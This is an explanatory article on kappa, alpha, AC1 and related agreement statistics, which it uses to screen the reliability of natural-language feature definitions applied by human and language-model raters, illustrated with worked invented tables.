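# Kappa and related agreement statistics as a reliability test for feature definitions written in natural language

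## What is a feature definition, and why test whether raters agree on it?

A feature definition is a question or description in ordinary language, with a set of permitted answers, that a reader uses to record whether a text or other object has some property. Researchers use these definitions to turn material such as interviews, stories or the output of language models into data they can count. Two careful readers may understand the same definition differently, and then the counts depend on who did the reading. Researchers therefore often have two or more people or models apply a definition independently to the same material, and check whether they agree more often than they would by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 when two raters agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as would be expected by chance.

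Suppose a researcher has 200 responses from a language model to factual questions and wants to know how many fit the definition "The response expresses uncertainty about its own answer", where the permitted answers are yes and no. The ambiguities in this definition become apparent only when someone reads the responses. One response gives a date and adds that historians dispute it. Another opens with "I think", perhaps only out of politeness. A third gives a confident diagnosis and then advises the user to see a doctor. The wording leaves all three cases open, so each reader has to decide them alone.

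### Where feature definitions come from

The oldest method is for researchers to write the definitions themselves and collect them in a codebook. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), for example, human coders looked for features of rituals such as synchronous singing and synchronous marching. A language model can also propose definitions after comparing texts. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 compare structured summaries of stories by a human author and five language models, and arrived at 304 questions about narrative. Other definitions describe units inside a neural network. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a procedure in which a language model drafts a description of a unit from examples, then predicts which new texts will activate it. Categories of model failure are also feature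 definitions. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), "Compositional Collapse" means that a model identifies a required part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it. The criteria of a grading rubric are feature definitions too, and *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) has people and language models apply such criteria to students' answers.

A feature definition includes the permitted answers as well as the question. Of the 304 questions in *StoryScope*, 44 take a yes or a no ("Does the narrator explicitly comment on themes beyond characters' perspectives?"), while the rest ask for a point on a scale, a category or several categories. In *Inter-annotator Agreement*, a handbook chapter on labelling language data, Artstein (2017) advises researchers who want to merge two labels to rewrite the guidelines and test again, because the available options influence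 which label a rater picks. Adding a third answer, "partly", to the uncertainty question would create a different definition that needed its own test.

### Two raters and a table

The things that raters label are items, here the 200 responses. A rater is a person or a language model that assigns a label to each item; the literature also speaks of coders, annotators and judges. Suppose that two raters work through the responses without consulting each other and produce these invented counts:

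| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **Rater A: no** | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| **Total** | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The raters gave the same label to 40 + 130 = 170 of the 200 responses, so their observed agreement, written P_o, is 0.85. The other 30 responses are the ones to reread. Among them, rater A said yes twice as often as rater B did, which suggests that A reads "expresses uncertainty" more broadly.

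The totals along the edges of the table, called marginals, show how often each rater used each label. Rater A used "yes" for 30% of the items and rater B for 25%. The table does not show the prevalence, which is the share of responses that truly express uncertainty. If both raters count polite phrases as doubt, the prevalence is lower than both of their figures.

### Why percentage agreement misleads

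An observed agreement of 85% means little unless we know how often the raters would have agreed by chance. Suppose a model rarely hedges, and two raters have stopped reading its responses. Each answers at random, with a 95% chance of "no" and a 5% chance of "yes". Both say "no" with probability 0.95² = 0.9025 and both say "yes" with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so they agree on 90.5% of the items on average, or about 181 out of 200. This is higher than the agreement between the two raters in the table, who did read the responses. On average, only 0.5 of those 181 agreements would be a shared "yes". Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, used the same figures to argue that raw agreement can't be interpreted on its own.

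Rare features make the problem worse. Artstein gives the example of searching for passages in which scientists rename a gene, where about 200 of more than 19,000 words or symbols belong to such a passage. If two raters each marked 200 words or symbols but had none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

Percent agreement also depends on how many answers raters can choose from. Carletta points out that raters who choose at random between two equally common labels agree half the time, and with four such labels they agree a quarter of the time. Percent agreement on a yes-or-no question therefore can't be compared directly with percent agreement on a five-point scale.

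Even perfect agreement may give no information about the definition. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) studies how language models refuse requests. Two annotators coded several features of the refusals in a sample of 100 responses, including "hedge", which is similar to the uncertainty example. Both answered "no" for every refusal they judged, so kappa is undefined for that feature, and their agreement doesn't show whether they would recognise the same hedge if one appeared.

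High percentage agreement can also mislead when the raters are language models. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports on three models that labelled the same material under identical prompts. For one category, nearly every label was "false", so percentage agreement was high, but kappa was low because the models did not label the same items "true". Kappa corrects for this by dividing the raters' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. This correction has its own problems when one label dominates, so a low kappa on such data also needs careful interpretation.

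### Reliability and validity

Agreement statistics measure reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent applications of a definition give the same labels. Validity is the degree to which those labels capture what the definition is meant to measure. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability with a mercury thermometer whose repeated readings vary by 0.1 degrees and an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and would remain so even if a misprinted scale made every reading five degrees too high.

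Raters can agree on a definition that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the researcher, to avoid disagreements over the uncertainty question, replaces it with "The response contains the word *may*, *might* or *perhaps*." Any two attentive raters will now agree on practically every response. Kappa would be close to 1, well above that of the original wording, even though the original was a better definition of uncertainty. Under the new definition, raters will mark "This medicine may cause drowsiness", a confident statement about a side effect, as uncertain, and will not mark "I could easily be wrong about this".

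Researchers want validity but test reliability first because most feature definitions have no answer key. For example, nobody has a list of which responses truly express uncertainty, so a rater's labels can only be checked against another rater's. In a 2017 chapter, Artstein treats reliability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for correct labels. If two raters often disagree on an item's label, either at least one of them is wrong each time or the definition does not suit the material. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) compare raters to witnesses. When witnesses contradict each other, it is hard to know what happened, but witnesses who agree may share the same prejudice.

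Raters must work independently and from written guidelines. If they discuss the hard cases first, their agreement reflects that discussion, which later readers of the definition will not have heard. Working independently does not rule out shared errors, where two raters make mistakes on the same items more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, raters with the same background can misread a sentence in the same way without ever discussing it.

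Even an accurate label may capture less than the feature's name suggests. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), which re-examines the *StoryScope* features, cautions that those under "Perspective" indicate certain aspects of narration but do not fully measure what literary theorists mean by voice. Showing that they measure even those aspects requires evidence other than rater agreement.

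### What a reliability screen decides

A reliability screen is a rule that keeps, revises or drops a feature definition according to how well independent raters agree when they apply it. It works on one definition at a time, because agreement can differ widely within a project and an average could hide the definitions that need work. In the ethnographic study, two people coded six features of synchronous behaviour in rituals. Only synchronous singing reached a kappa of 0.80, while marching and generic movement in synchrony fell below 0.40. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* reports a similar spread in agreement among human graders of economics answers. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters, was 0.680 for a formal yes-or-no check and 0.173 for a yes-or-no judgement about argumentation.

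Beesetty shows what can happen when a definition is used without first testing whether raters agree on it. A language model sorted the failures of twelve models on mathematics problems into categories, and Compositional Collapse came out as the most frequent in all twelve. Native speakers of the eleven languages in the test then judged 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the classifying model almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.932) but hardly at all on whether the failure was a Collapse (0.093). A low kappa does not by itself show that the definition is unreliable, however. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.659 on the cases where they gave a definite answer, so people could apply the category with some consistency. When Beesetty gave the same model the exact instructions that the people had received, its kappa with the second group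 rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the cases it labelled definitely. A model should therefore be treated as one rater only in combination with a particular prompt and settings.

What agreement can show depends on who the raters are. When the raters are two people, it tests whether different readers understand the words in the same way. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged a system's interpretations of units inside a language model. Their agreement was 0.841 on how plausible an interpretation was and 0.576 on a set of relation labels. Part of that gap comes from scoring, because the first figure is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

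Comparing a person's labels with a language model's usually tests whether the model applies the definition as a person would, so that it can take over the labelling. Russell and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.84 between people and Gemini 3 Flash on 240 pairs of a story and a feature. The model then supplied values for 304 features in 61,608 stories, nearly 19 million values, so the human check covered only a tiny sample. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used percentage agreement instead. They wrote definitions of ambition, envy and two other concepts, and revised a model's prompt until it matched more than 90% of at least 360 labels that people had assigned using the same definitions. If about half of those examples contained the concept, as the dataset was designed to ensure, chance agreement would be only about 50%, so 90% is much stronger evidence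 of agreement than it would be for a rare feature. The labels were then used to train detectors for each concept in the internal activity of other models, so any ambiguity in the written definition also affects the detector.

A screen with human and model raters still needs a standard of comparison. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares each model with individual human coders, so that human-model agreement can be compared directly with agreement between humans. A kappa of 0.5 between a person and a model looks poor if two people reach 0.9 on the same definition, but unremarkable if they also reach 0.5.

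Two language models are the cheapest pair of raters, and they may be the only affordable pair when there are hundreds of definitions to test. Their agreement shows that both models respond to the wording in the same way, but people might respond differently. Shared errors are a particular worry because models can learn the same habits from similar training data.

### Origins of the practice

The statistics predate the models by more than half a century. Psychologists and researchers in content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts into categories, had long relied on people to assign the categories and needed to show that the results did not depend on who assigned them. Artstein and Poesio trace the three best-known coefficients to Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein in 1954, William Scott in 1955 and Jacob Cohen in 1960. Scott objected that percentage agreement favours schemes with few categories.

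Computational linguistics adopted the practice in the 1990s. Carletta recalls that dialogue researchers could previously support a distinction with a few examples and their own interpretation of them, and readers judged whether it sounded plausible. Those who measured agreement used several incompatible percentages. Carletta proposed that the field adopt kappa from content analysis. Like Klaus Krippendorff, a leading methodologist in content analysis, she held that the important question is how well complete novices can apply written instructions. On that view, comparing a novice with an expert tests how well the instructions convey what the expert has in mind, as much as it tests the novice. Her proposal soon became the standard, though the coefficient she recommended as kappa was, strictly speaking, derived from Scott's.

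Researchers first used language models as raters and later had them write the definitions as well. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare the outputs of two models and propose traits on which they differed, such as a tone that runs from formal to friendly. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then judged which output in each pair ranked higher on each trait, and the system discarded traits on which their kappa fell below 0.2. Dunlap and colleagues call a trait "well-defined" when multiple evaluators agree on how to order outputs along it, and in the automated procedure these evaluators can all be language models.

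For *IdeaLens* (2026), a system that detects AI-generated ideas in long texts, GPT-5.6 Sol read sets of 10,000 outline items, half apparently human and half apparently machine-made. It proposed 207 features, each with a description and instructions for assigning it. Two raters then applied 79 of these features to 13,616 items. Their labels showed substantial agreement when measured with Gwet's AC1, but not with Krippendorff's alpha.

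## How is agreement beyond chance calculated?

Most agreement coefficients start from two numbers: the observed agreement, P_o, and the expected agreement, P_e, which is the share of items on which the raters would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa and its closest relatives combine them in the same way:

coefficient = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

If chance alone would produce matches on 60% of the items and the raters matched on 80%, they exceeded chance by 20 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the coefficient is 0.5.

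Observed agreement (P_o) can be counted from the labels, but calculating chance agreement (P_e) requires an assumption about how raters would label if they ignored the items. More than one assumption is plausible. Artstein and Poesio show that the three best-known coefficients (Bennett's S, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa) differ only in this assumption. Gwet's AC1 also differs from them only in this assumption, as does Krippendorff's alpha apart from a small correction.

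### One table, five coefficients

Suppose that raters A and B go through the 200 responses again with a second definition, "The response points out a mistake in the user's question", and produce these invented counts:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Rater A: no** | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| **Total** | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agree on 30 + 140 = 170 responses, so P_o is 0.85, the same as for the uncertainty question.

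Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement, P_e, as if each rater kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Rater A says yes to 20% of the responses and rater B to 25%. By chance, they would both say yes with probability 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 and both say no with probability 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so P_e is 0.65. With observed agreement of 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57. Chance would produce 130 matches in 200 responses. The raters matched on 170, which is 40 of the 70 possible matches beyond chance.

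The same steps give a kappa of 0.625 for the uncertainty question, where P_e was only 0.60 because rater A used "yes" more often. The raters disagreed on 30 responses under each definition, yet a screen that requires a kappa of at least 0.6 would keep the uncertainty definition and drop the other.

Scott's pi assumes that both raters draw their labels from one shared set of frequencies, which it estimates by pooling their labels. A and B gave 90 yeses among their 400 labels, a share of 0.225. P_e is therefore 0.225² + 0.775² = 0.65125, and pi is 0.19875 / 0.34875 = 0.57. Pi is never higher than kappa, and the two are equal when both raters have the same label frequencies. They differ more when one rater says yes much more often than the other. If a person labels 40 of 200 responses yes, and a model labels the same 40 and 60 others yes, kappa is 0.40 and pi is 0.34. Artstein and Poesio explain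 that pi estimates chance agreement between arbitrary raters, while kappa estimates it for the particular raters who produced the labels. Statisticians still disagree about which baseline is right.

Krippendorff's alpha pools the labels as pi does, but works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If D_o is 1 − P_o and D_e is 1 − P_e, this is the common formula rearranged. In the example, D_o is 30/200 = 0.15. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 400, without replacement, differ. That probability is 2 × (90/400) × (310/399) = 0.3496, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.3496 = 0.57. Scott's calculation is equivalent to drawing with replacement, and the difference matters only in small samples. If two raters had labelled ten items and reached a pi of 0.57, alpha would be 0.59.

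Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S assumes that a rater answering at random would pick each permitted answer equally often, regardless of how often the raters actually used each label. With two permitted answers, P_e is 0.5, and S is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70.

For two labels, S equals the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. PABAK replaces the two agreement counts, 30 and 140, with their average of 85, and the two disagreement counts, 10 and 20, with their average of 15. Cohen's kappa is then calculated on the adjusted table, where each rater says yes exactly half the time. S and PABAK both reduce to 2 × P_o − 1, so for a yes-or-no definition they are percentage agreement on a different scale, and an S of 0.6 corresponds to 80% agreement.

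Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that raters guess on only some items, and that only the guesses can produce chance agreement. On a yes-or-no question, a guess matches the other rater's label half the time, so P_e for his coefficient, AC1, is half the probability that at least one rater is guessing. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it with 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of yeses. This expression measures how evenly the raters use the two labels, from 0 when every label is the same to 1 when half are yes. In the example, it is 4 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.6975, so P_e is half of that, 0.34875, and AC1 is 0.50125 / 0.65125 = 0.77.

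For two labels, Gwet's expected agreement (P_e) is always 1 minus Scott's. As one label becomes rarer, Scott's P_e approaches 1 and Gwet's approaches 0, so Gwet's AC1 and Scott's pi can differ greatly for a rare feature.

| Coefficient | What P_e assumes about chance | P_e | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater keeps their own label frequencies | 0.650 | 0.57 |
| Scott's pi | Both raters share the pooled frequencies | 0.651 | 0.57 |
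| Krippendorff's alpha | As pi, but drawing labels without replacement | 0.650 | 0.57 |
| Bennett's S, PABAK | Both answers are equally likely | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Only guesses can match by chance | 0.349 | 0.77 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, the definition fails on kappa, pi and alpha but passes on S and AC1. Every coefficient is calculated from the same labels, so the higher values are no evidence that the wording is clearer. Agreement on the *IdeaLens* features likewise looked substantial by AC1 but not by alpha. A researcher who calculates several coefficients and reports only the highest has in effect lowered the cut-off. Reporting the four counts from the table guards against this, because readers can then calculate any coefficient they prefer.

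The list of permitted answers can also change the result. If the raters had a third option, "cannot tell", and never used it, kappa, pi and alpha would not change, because they depend only on the labels the raters used. S would rise from 0.70 to 0.775, because it would be calculated as if a random rater picked each answer a third of the time. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject S partly for this reason. AC1 has the same problem. Its general formula for chance agreement adds up p(1 − p) over all the labels and divides by the number of available labels minus one, so the unused option would raise AC1 from 0.77 to 0.82.

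### More than two raters

With three raters, two may match on an item while the third differs. In 1971, Joseph Fleiss published a solution that counts matching pairs of raters. Three raters form three pairs. If all three agree, the item scores 1, and if they split two to one, only one pair matches and the item scores 1/3. P_o is the average score over all items.

Suppose a third rater, C, labels the same 200 responses for mistakes in the user's question. All three raters agree on 160 of them and split two to one on the other 40, so P_o is (160 + 40/3) / 200 = 0.867. Fleiss computes P_e as Scott does, from the pooled labels. If C said yes 45 times, there are 135 yeses among 600 labels, a share of 0.225 as before, and P_e is again 0.651. Fleiss's kappa is 0.62.

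The coefficient rose from 0.57 to 0.62 because C matched each of the other two on 175 responses, while A and B matched each other on only 170. Adding raters doesn't by itself raise or lower the coefficient, but it makes the result less dependent on the habits of two people, which matters if the definition is meant for readers in general.

Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, and equals pi when there are two raters. In 1982, Davies and Fleiss proposed a separate extension of Cohen's kappa that uses each rater's own label frequencies. A paper that reports "kappa" for three or more raters should therefore specify which one it used. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of labels for every item, but different raters may label different items, so it suits projects that divide the work among a large pool of raters.

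Artstein and Poesio prefer these extensions to the common practice of averaging kappa over all pairs of raters. The pairwise kappas are still worth checking when deciding what to do with a definition. In the example, if C sides equally often with A and with B where those two disagree, the pairwise kappas are 0.57, 0.63 and 0.66, so no rater is an outlier. If A and B had agreed closely and both differed from C, the first thing to check would be whether C had understood the instructions.

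### Ordered answers

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. If the permitted answers are "no", "partly" and "yes", a "no" against a "partly" counts as heavily as a "no" against a "yes". *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that allows partial credit. The researcher gives each pair of labels a weight, usually 0 for identical labels and 1 for the worst disagreement. Weighted kappa is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the average weight over the items and D_e is the average weight that chance would produce if each rater kept their own label frequencies.

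Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two coders sort 100 dialogue utterances into statements, requests for information and checks, with checks treated as midway between the other two. The coders agree on 88 utterances. On six of the others, one coder chose request and the other chose statement, a disagreement with a weight of 1. On the remaining six, one chose request and the other chose check, which has a weight of 0.5. The observed disagreement, D_o, is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.09, and the disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is 0.49. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − D_o / D_e = 0.82, compared with 0.80 for plain kappa.

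The researcher chooses the weights, which are often linear or quadratic. Linear weights grow in proportion to the distance between two answers, so on a five-point scale a gap of four points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Quadratic weights grow with the square of the distance, so the same gap counts sixteen times as much. In the dialogue example, squaring the distances reduces the middle weight to 0.25 and raises weighted kappa to 0.83. This change is small, but it can be much larger on a long scale where most disagreements are between neighbouring points.

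Alpha handles ordered answers similarly, but uses a distance between labels instead of a weight. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated how newspaper articles portrayed a candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when calculated for unordered categories and 0.76 when calculated for ranks, because most disagreements were between ratings only one step apart.

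A gap of this size suggests that the observers had a similar idea of what the scale measures but drew the lines between neighbouring answers in different places. The remedy is to describe those boundaries more precisely, or to merge answers that raters can't tell apart and then test the new version. The ordered figure may be more relevant if the analysis only needs an approximate position on the scale, but the unordered figure is a better guide if the researcher plans to count how many items received exactly a 3.

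Correlation cannot replace either figure. If one rater scores every response exactly one point higher than the other, their scores correlate perfectly, although the two never give the same score. Hayes and Krippendorff raise a similar objection to Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha despite the similar name. Cronbach's alpha measures whether raters' scores are consistent with one another and is insensitive to how far they agree.

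### Missing labels

Kappa and pi can only include items that both raters labeled, and Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of labels for every item. In real projects, labels are often missing. A person may skip an item or run out of time, and a language model may refuse to answer or return an answer that isn't permitted.

Alpha can be calculated when some labels are missing, because it compares pairs of labels given to the same item. An item with four labels provides six pairs, while an item with only one provides none and is excluded. In the newspaper example, five observers made only 159 of the 200 possible judgements of 40 articles. Hayes and Krippendorff calculated alpha from the available pairs, so they did not have to discard an article just because one observer had missed it.

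Alpha can be calculated when labels are missing, but if raters skip the responses they find hardest, it describes how well the definition works on the easier ones. Similarly, Beesetty's kappa of 0.659 between two groups of native speakers covered only cases where they gave a definite answer. A researcher should report how many labels are missing for each definition and check which items they belong to. When "cannot tell" is a permitted answer, it counts as a label, and recoding it as missing usually raises agreement by removing the cases where the wording helped the raters least.

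### Questions with several answers

Some definitions ask raters to choose all the answers that apply. For example, a definition might ask how a response signals uncertainty and offer "hedging words", "a stated probability", "mention of a dispute" and "advice to consult an expert". Suppose rater A chooses hedging words and mention of a dispute, and rater B chooses only hedging words. If only identical sets count as agreement, this partial overlap is scored as complete disagreement, the same as no overlap.

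Alpha can instead use a distance between sets. The simplest common choice is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, the number of answers both raters chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Here the raters share one answer out of two, so the distance is 0.5. MASI, which Rebecca Passonneau developed for annotations of this kind, also depends on how the sets overlap. It multiplies the Jaccard similarity by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and by 0 if they have nothing in common. The MASI distance is 1 minus the result. Rater B's set lies inside rater A's, so the MASI similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and the distance is 0.67.

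The same pair of answers thus has a distance of 1, 0.5 or 0.67, depending on the measure. Artstein and Poesio warn that each choice of distance gives a different alpha for the same labels, which makes the values hard to interpret. A single alpha also doesn't show which answer option caused the disagreement. For a screen, treating each option as a separate yes-or-no question with its own coefficient is often more useful. If raters agree well on "a stated probability" but poorly on "hedging words", the researcher knows to rewrite the second phrase.

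### Zero, negative and undefined values

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agreed exactly as often as their label frequencies would produce by chance, which can still be often. With the frequencies in the table above, A and B would have a kappa of 0 if they matched on 130 of the 200 responses, including 10 that both labeled yes. Knowing A's label for a response would then not help predict B's.

Kappa can be 0 even when both raters answer carefully, because each may consistently apply a clear interpretation that is unrelated to the other's. For the uncertainty question, one rater might look only for hedging words and the other only for mentions of a scholarly dispute. If these occur independently in the sample, kappa will be close to 0 and the definition will need rewriting.

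Kappa falls below 0 when raters agree less often than expected by chance. A strongly negative value usually points to a reversal, for example if one rater took "yes" to mean that a response passed a check and the other took it to mean the response had a problem. Software that reads a model's answers in the wrong order can have the same effect. A value just below 0 is rarely worth interpreting as a reversal. Gwet describes two raters who agreed on 118 of 125 cases (94.4%) but had a pi of −0.03, because nearly every label was the same and the few exceptions never fell on the same case.

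Kappa's lowest possible value depends on how often each rater uses each label. Kappa can reach −1 only if both raters use each of two labels half the time and disagree on every item. If A answers yes for 40 of 200 responses and B for 50, they can disagree on at most 90, so kappa cannot fall below −0.29. Their unequal totals also force at least 10 disagreements, which limits kappa to a maximum of 0.86.

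Kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same label, as the two annotators did when they found no hedge in any refusal. Observed and expected agreement are then both 1, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Pi and alpha are also undefined in this case, while S and AC1 equal 1.

Researchers who screen hundreds of definitions automatically need to decide in advance how to handle these cases. In his simulations, Gwet avoided undefined values by replacing an expected agreement of 1 with 0.99999. When observed agreement is perfect, this makes kappa exactly 1, so a screen that did the same would give its highest score to a feature that neither rater ever found. If only one rater uses a single label throughout, kappa is defined but always equals 0. For example, if A says no to all 200 responses and B says yes to 5 of them, observed and expected agreement are both 0.975. The same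 rare feature could therefore score 1 or 0, depending on whether one rater happened to mark a few items. In both cases the sample contains too few examples to test the definition, and the researcher needs to find more items that might have the feature before deciding whether to keep it.

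## What does the correction for chance assume, and why can kappa be low when raters almost always agree?

The choice between models of chance matters little when "yes" and "no" are both common, but it can decide the result when a feature is rare. Two raters who agree on 98% of the items may then have a kappa of zero.

### What "chance" means in each coefficient

Cohen's model defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if one rater's labels were shuffled at random among the responses. For the 200 responses that raters A and B checked for mistakes in the user's question, P_e was 0.65. This means that if B's labels were shuffled many times, they would match A's on 65% of the responses on average.

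The shuffle breaks the link between labels and items but keeps each rater's label frequencies. Suppose only 5% of the responses have a feature and both raters correctly answer "no" for nearly all the others. Most of those answers would still match after a shuffle, so they add little to kappa. The formula makes the same correction whether a rater says "no" 95% of the time because the feature is rare or because the rater isn't paying attention.

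Scott's and Krippendorff's models pool the raters' labels, so they treat a difference in how often the raters say yes as disagreement, whereas Cohen's treats it as a habit of each rater. Bennett's S ignores label frequencies and assumes that chance labelling is a coin toss for every item. Gwet's model assumes a coin toss only for items that the raters can't decide, so matching noes on easy items count as real agreement. The expected agreement in Cohen's kappa can approach 1, but *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on kappa's behaviour with lopsided labels, points out that in Gwet's AC1 it can't exceed 0.5.

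### Do raters guess like this?

A competent rater who sees that a response corrects the user's date answers "yes" because of the correction, not to fill a quota of yeses. *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2012) criticises agreement indices in general for this kind of mismatch between assumed and actual rater behaviour. It analyses 22 indices, 18 of them adjusted for chance, and identifies 24 assumptions, most of which the literature had never examined. It illustrates these assumptions with 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities. *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, a rejoinder in the dispute that followed, summarises the paper's conclusion that every index makes some unrealistic assumption about how coders behave, and that Krippendorff's alpha makes more of them than any other.

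Part of the disagreement is about what chance agreement should depend on. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, list three candidates: the number of categories, how unevenly the labels are distributed, and the difficulty of the task. Difficulty is the most natural choice if raters guess mainly when they are stuck, but kappa's estimate of chance agreement, P_e, can fall as the task gets harder. Suppose 5% of items have a feature and two raters each label 90% of items correctly, whether or not the feature is present. Each says yes to 14% of the items, and P_e is 0.76. If the task becomes harder and they are right only 70% of the time, each says yes to 32%, because they make many more mistakes on items without the feature. P_e falls to 0.56, although the raters are presumably guessing more.

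*We Agreed to Measure Agreement* quotes Krippendorff's reply that most of the supposed discoveries came from being "led astray by strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". He maintained that alpha is the standard measure of reliability. A more technical defence of these coefficients is that P_e sets the zero point of the scale, which is the agreement to expect from labels that carry no information about the items, so it doesn't have to describe what raters do. Anyone who uses the labels as data needs to know how far the observed agreement is from that point, however the raters chose the labels.

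This defence works for testing a feature definition if "chance" is not taken literally. A P_e of 0.65 means that labels with the same frequencies, but no connection to the responses, would have matched on 65% of the responses, not that A and B guessed on 65% of them. The level of agreement that gives a kappa of zero still depends on the label frequencies, so kappas from samples with different prevalence are not directly comparable.

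### How prevalence changes kappa

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let π be the prevalence (unrelated to Scott's pi). A rater's sensitivity is the share of items with the feature that the rater labels yes, and specificity is the share of items without it that the rater labels no. Let J be sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who says yes equally often whether or not the feature is present.

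Suppose both raters have the same sensitivity and specificity, and their errors are independent once the true label is known. Each then says yes at the rate

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Both say yes with probability π × sensitivity² + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)². If their labels were unrelated, that probability would be q². The difference between the two simplifies to J²π(1 − π). The raters exceed chance by the same amount on "no", so P_o − P_e is 2J²π(1 − π). Since 1 − P_e is 2q(1 − q), dividing gives

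kappa = J²π(1 − π) / [q(1 − q)]

The term π(1 − π) measures how much the items truly vary, and q(1 − q) measures how much the labels vary. Kappa falls when errors produce most of the variation in the labels.

With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, each rater is right on 90% of the items at any prevalence. Raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so P_o is always 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. *Annotation Agreement in the LLM Era* (Zhao, 2026), a lecture at Brandeis University, uses the same values to show that kappa changes a great deal with prevalence. The two middle columns below follow from the same model.

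| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Share of A's yeses that B also labels yes | Share of A's yeses that are correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

At 5% prevalence, 50 of 1,000 responses have the feature. Rater A finds 45 of them but also says yes to 95 of the other 950. Rater B has the same counts but makes mostly different mistakes. B says yes to only 50 of the 140 responses that A said yes to.

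For a rare feature, false yeses cause most of the reduction in kappa. If specificity rises to 0.99 while sensitivity stays at 0.9, kappa at 5% prevalence is 0.73, and with no false yeses it is 0.90. A rare feature can therefore have a high kappa, but only if its definition excludes near misses very reliably. At 1% prevalence, even a specificity of 0.99 gives a kappa of only 0.42.

The effect is symmetrical in this example, so a feature present in 90% of items also has a kappa of 0.39. A researcher who ranks definitions by kappa is therefore partly ranking them by prevalence. The same definition, applied by the same raters with the same accuracy, could pass on one collection of texts and fail on another.

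Raters rarely make fully independent errors. If both tend to misjudge the same difficult items, they agree more often than the formula predicts.

### The paradoxes of Feinstein and Cicchetti

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two puzzling properties of kappa in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. The better-known one is the prevalence paradox, in which observed agreement is high but kappa is low because one label dominates. Zhao illustrates it with two tables of 100 items, each with 82% agreement. In the first, the raters agree on 41 positives and 41 negatives, and kappa is 0.64. In the second, they agree on 78 positives and only 4 negatives, and kappa is 0.22.

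Their other paradox is that, for the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters use the labels at different rates. In the earlier example, the person labeled 40 of 200 responses yes, and the model labeled the same 40 and 60 others yes, which gave a kappa of 0.40. If the 40 shared yeses stayed the same but the 60 disagreements were split equally, each rater would label 70 responses yes, and kappa would drop to 0.34.

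Kappa is higher when the disagreements all go one way because unequal frequencies make accidental matches less likely, which lowers P_e. The higher kappa also reflects a real regularity, since the model's "no" always predicts the person's "no". This pattern suggests that one of them reads the definition more strictly, and a sentence about where to draw the line might fix it. But the one-sided case is worse for a researcher who wants to know how common the feature is, because the person's answer is 20% and the model's is 50%. Scott's pi is 0.34 in both cases because it calculates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' frequencies.

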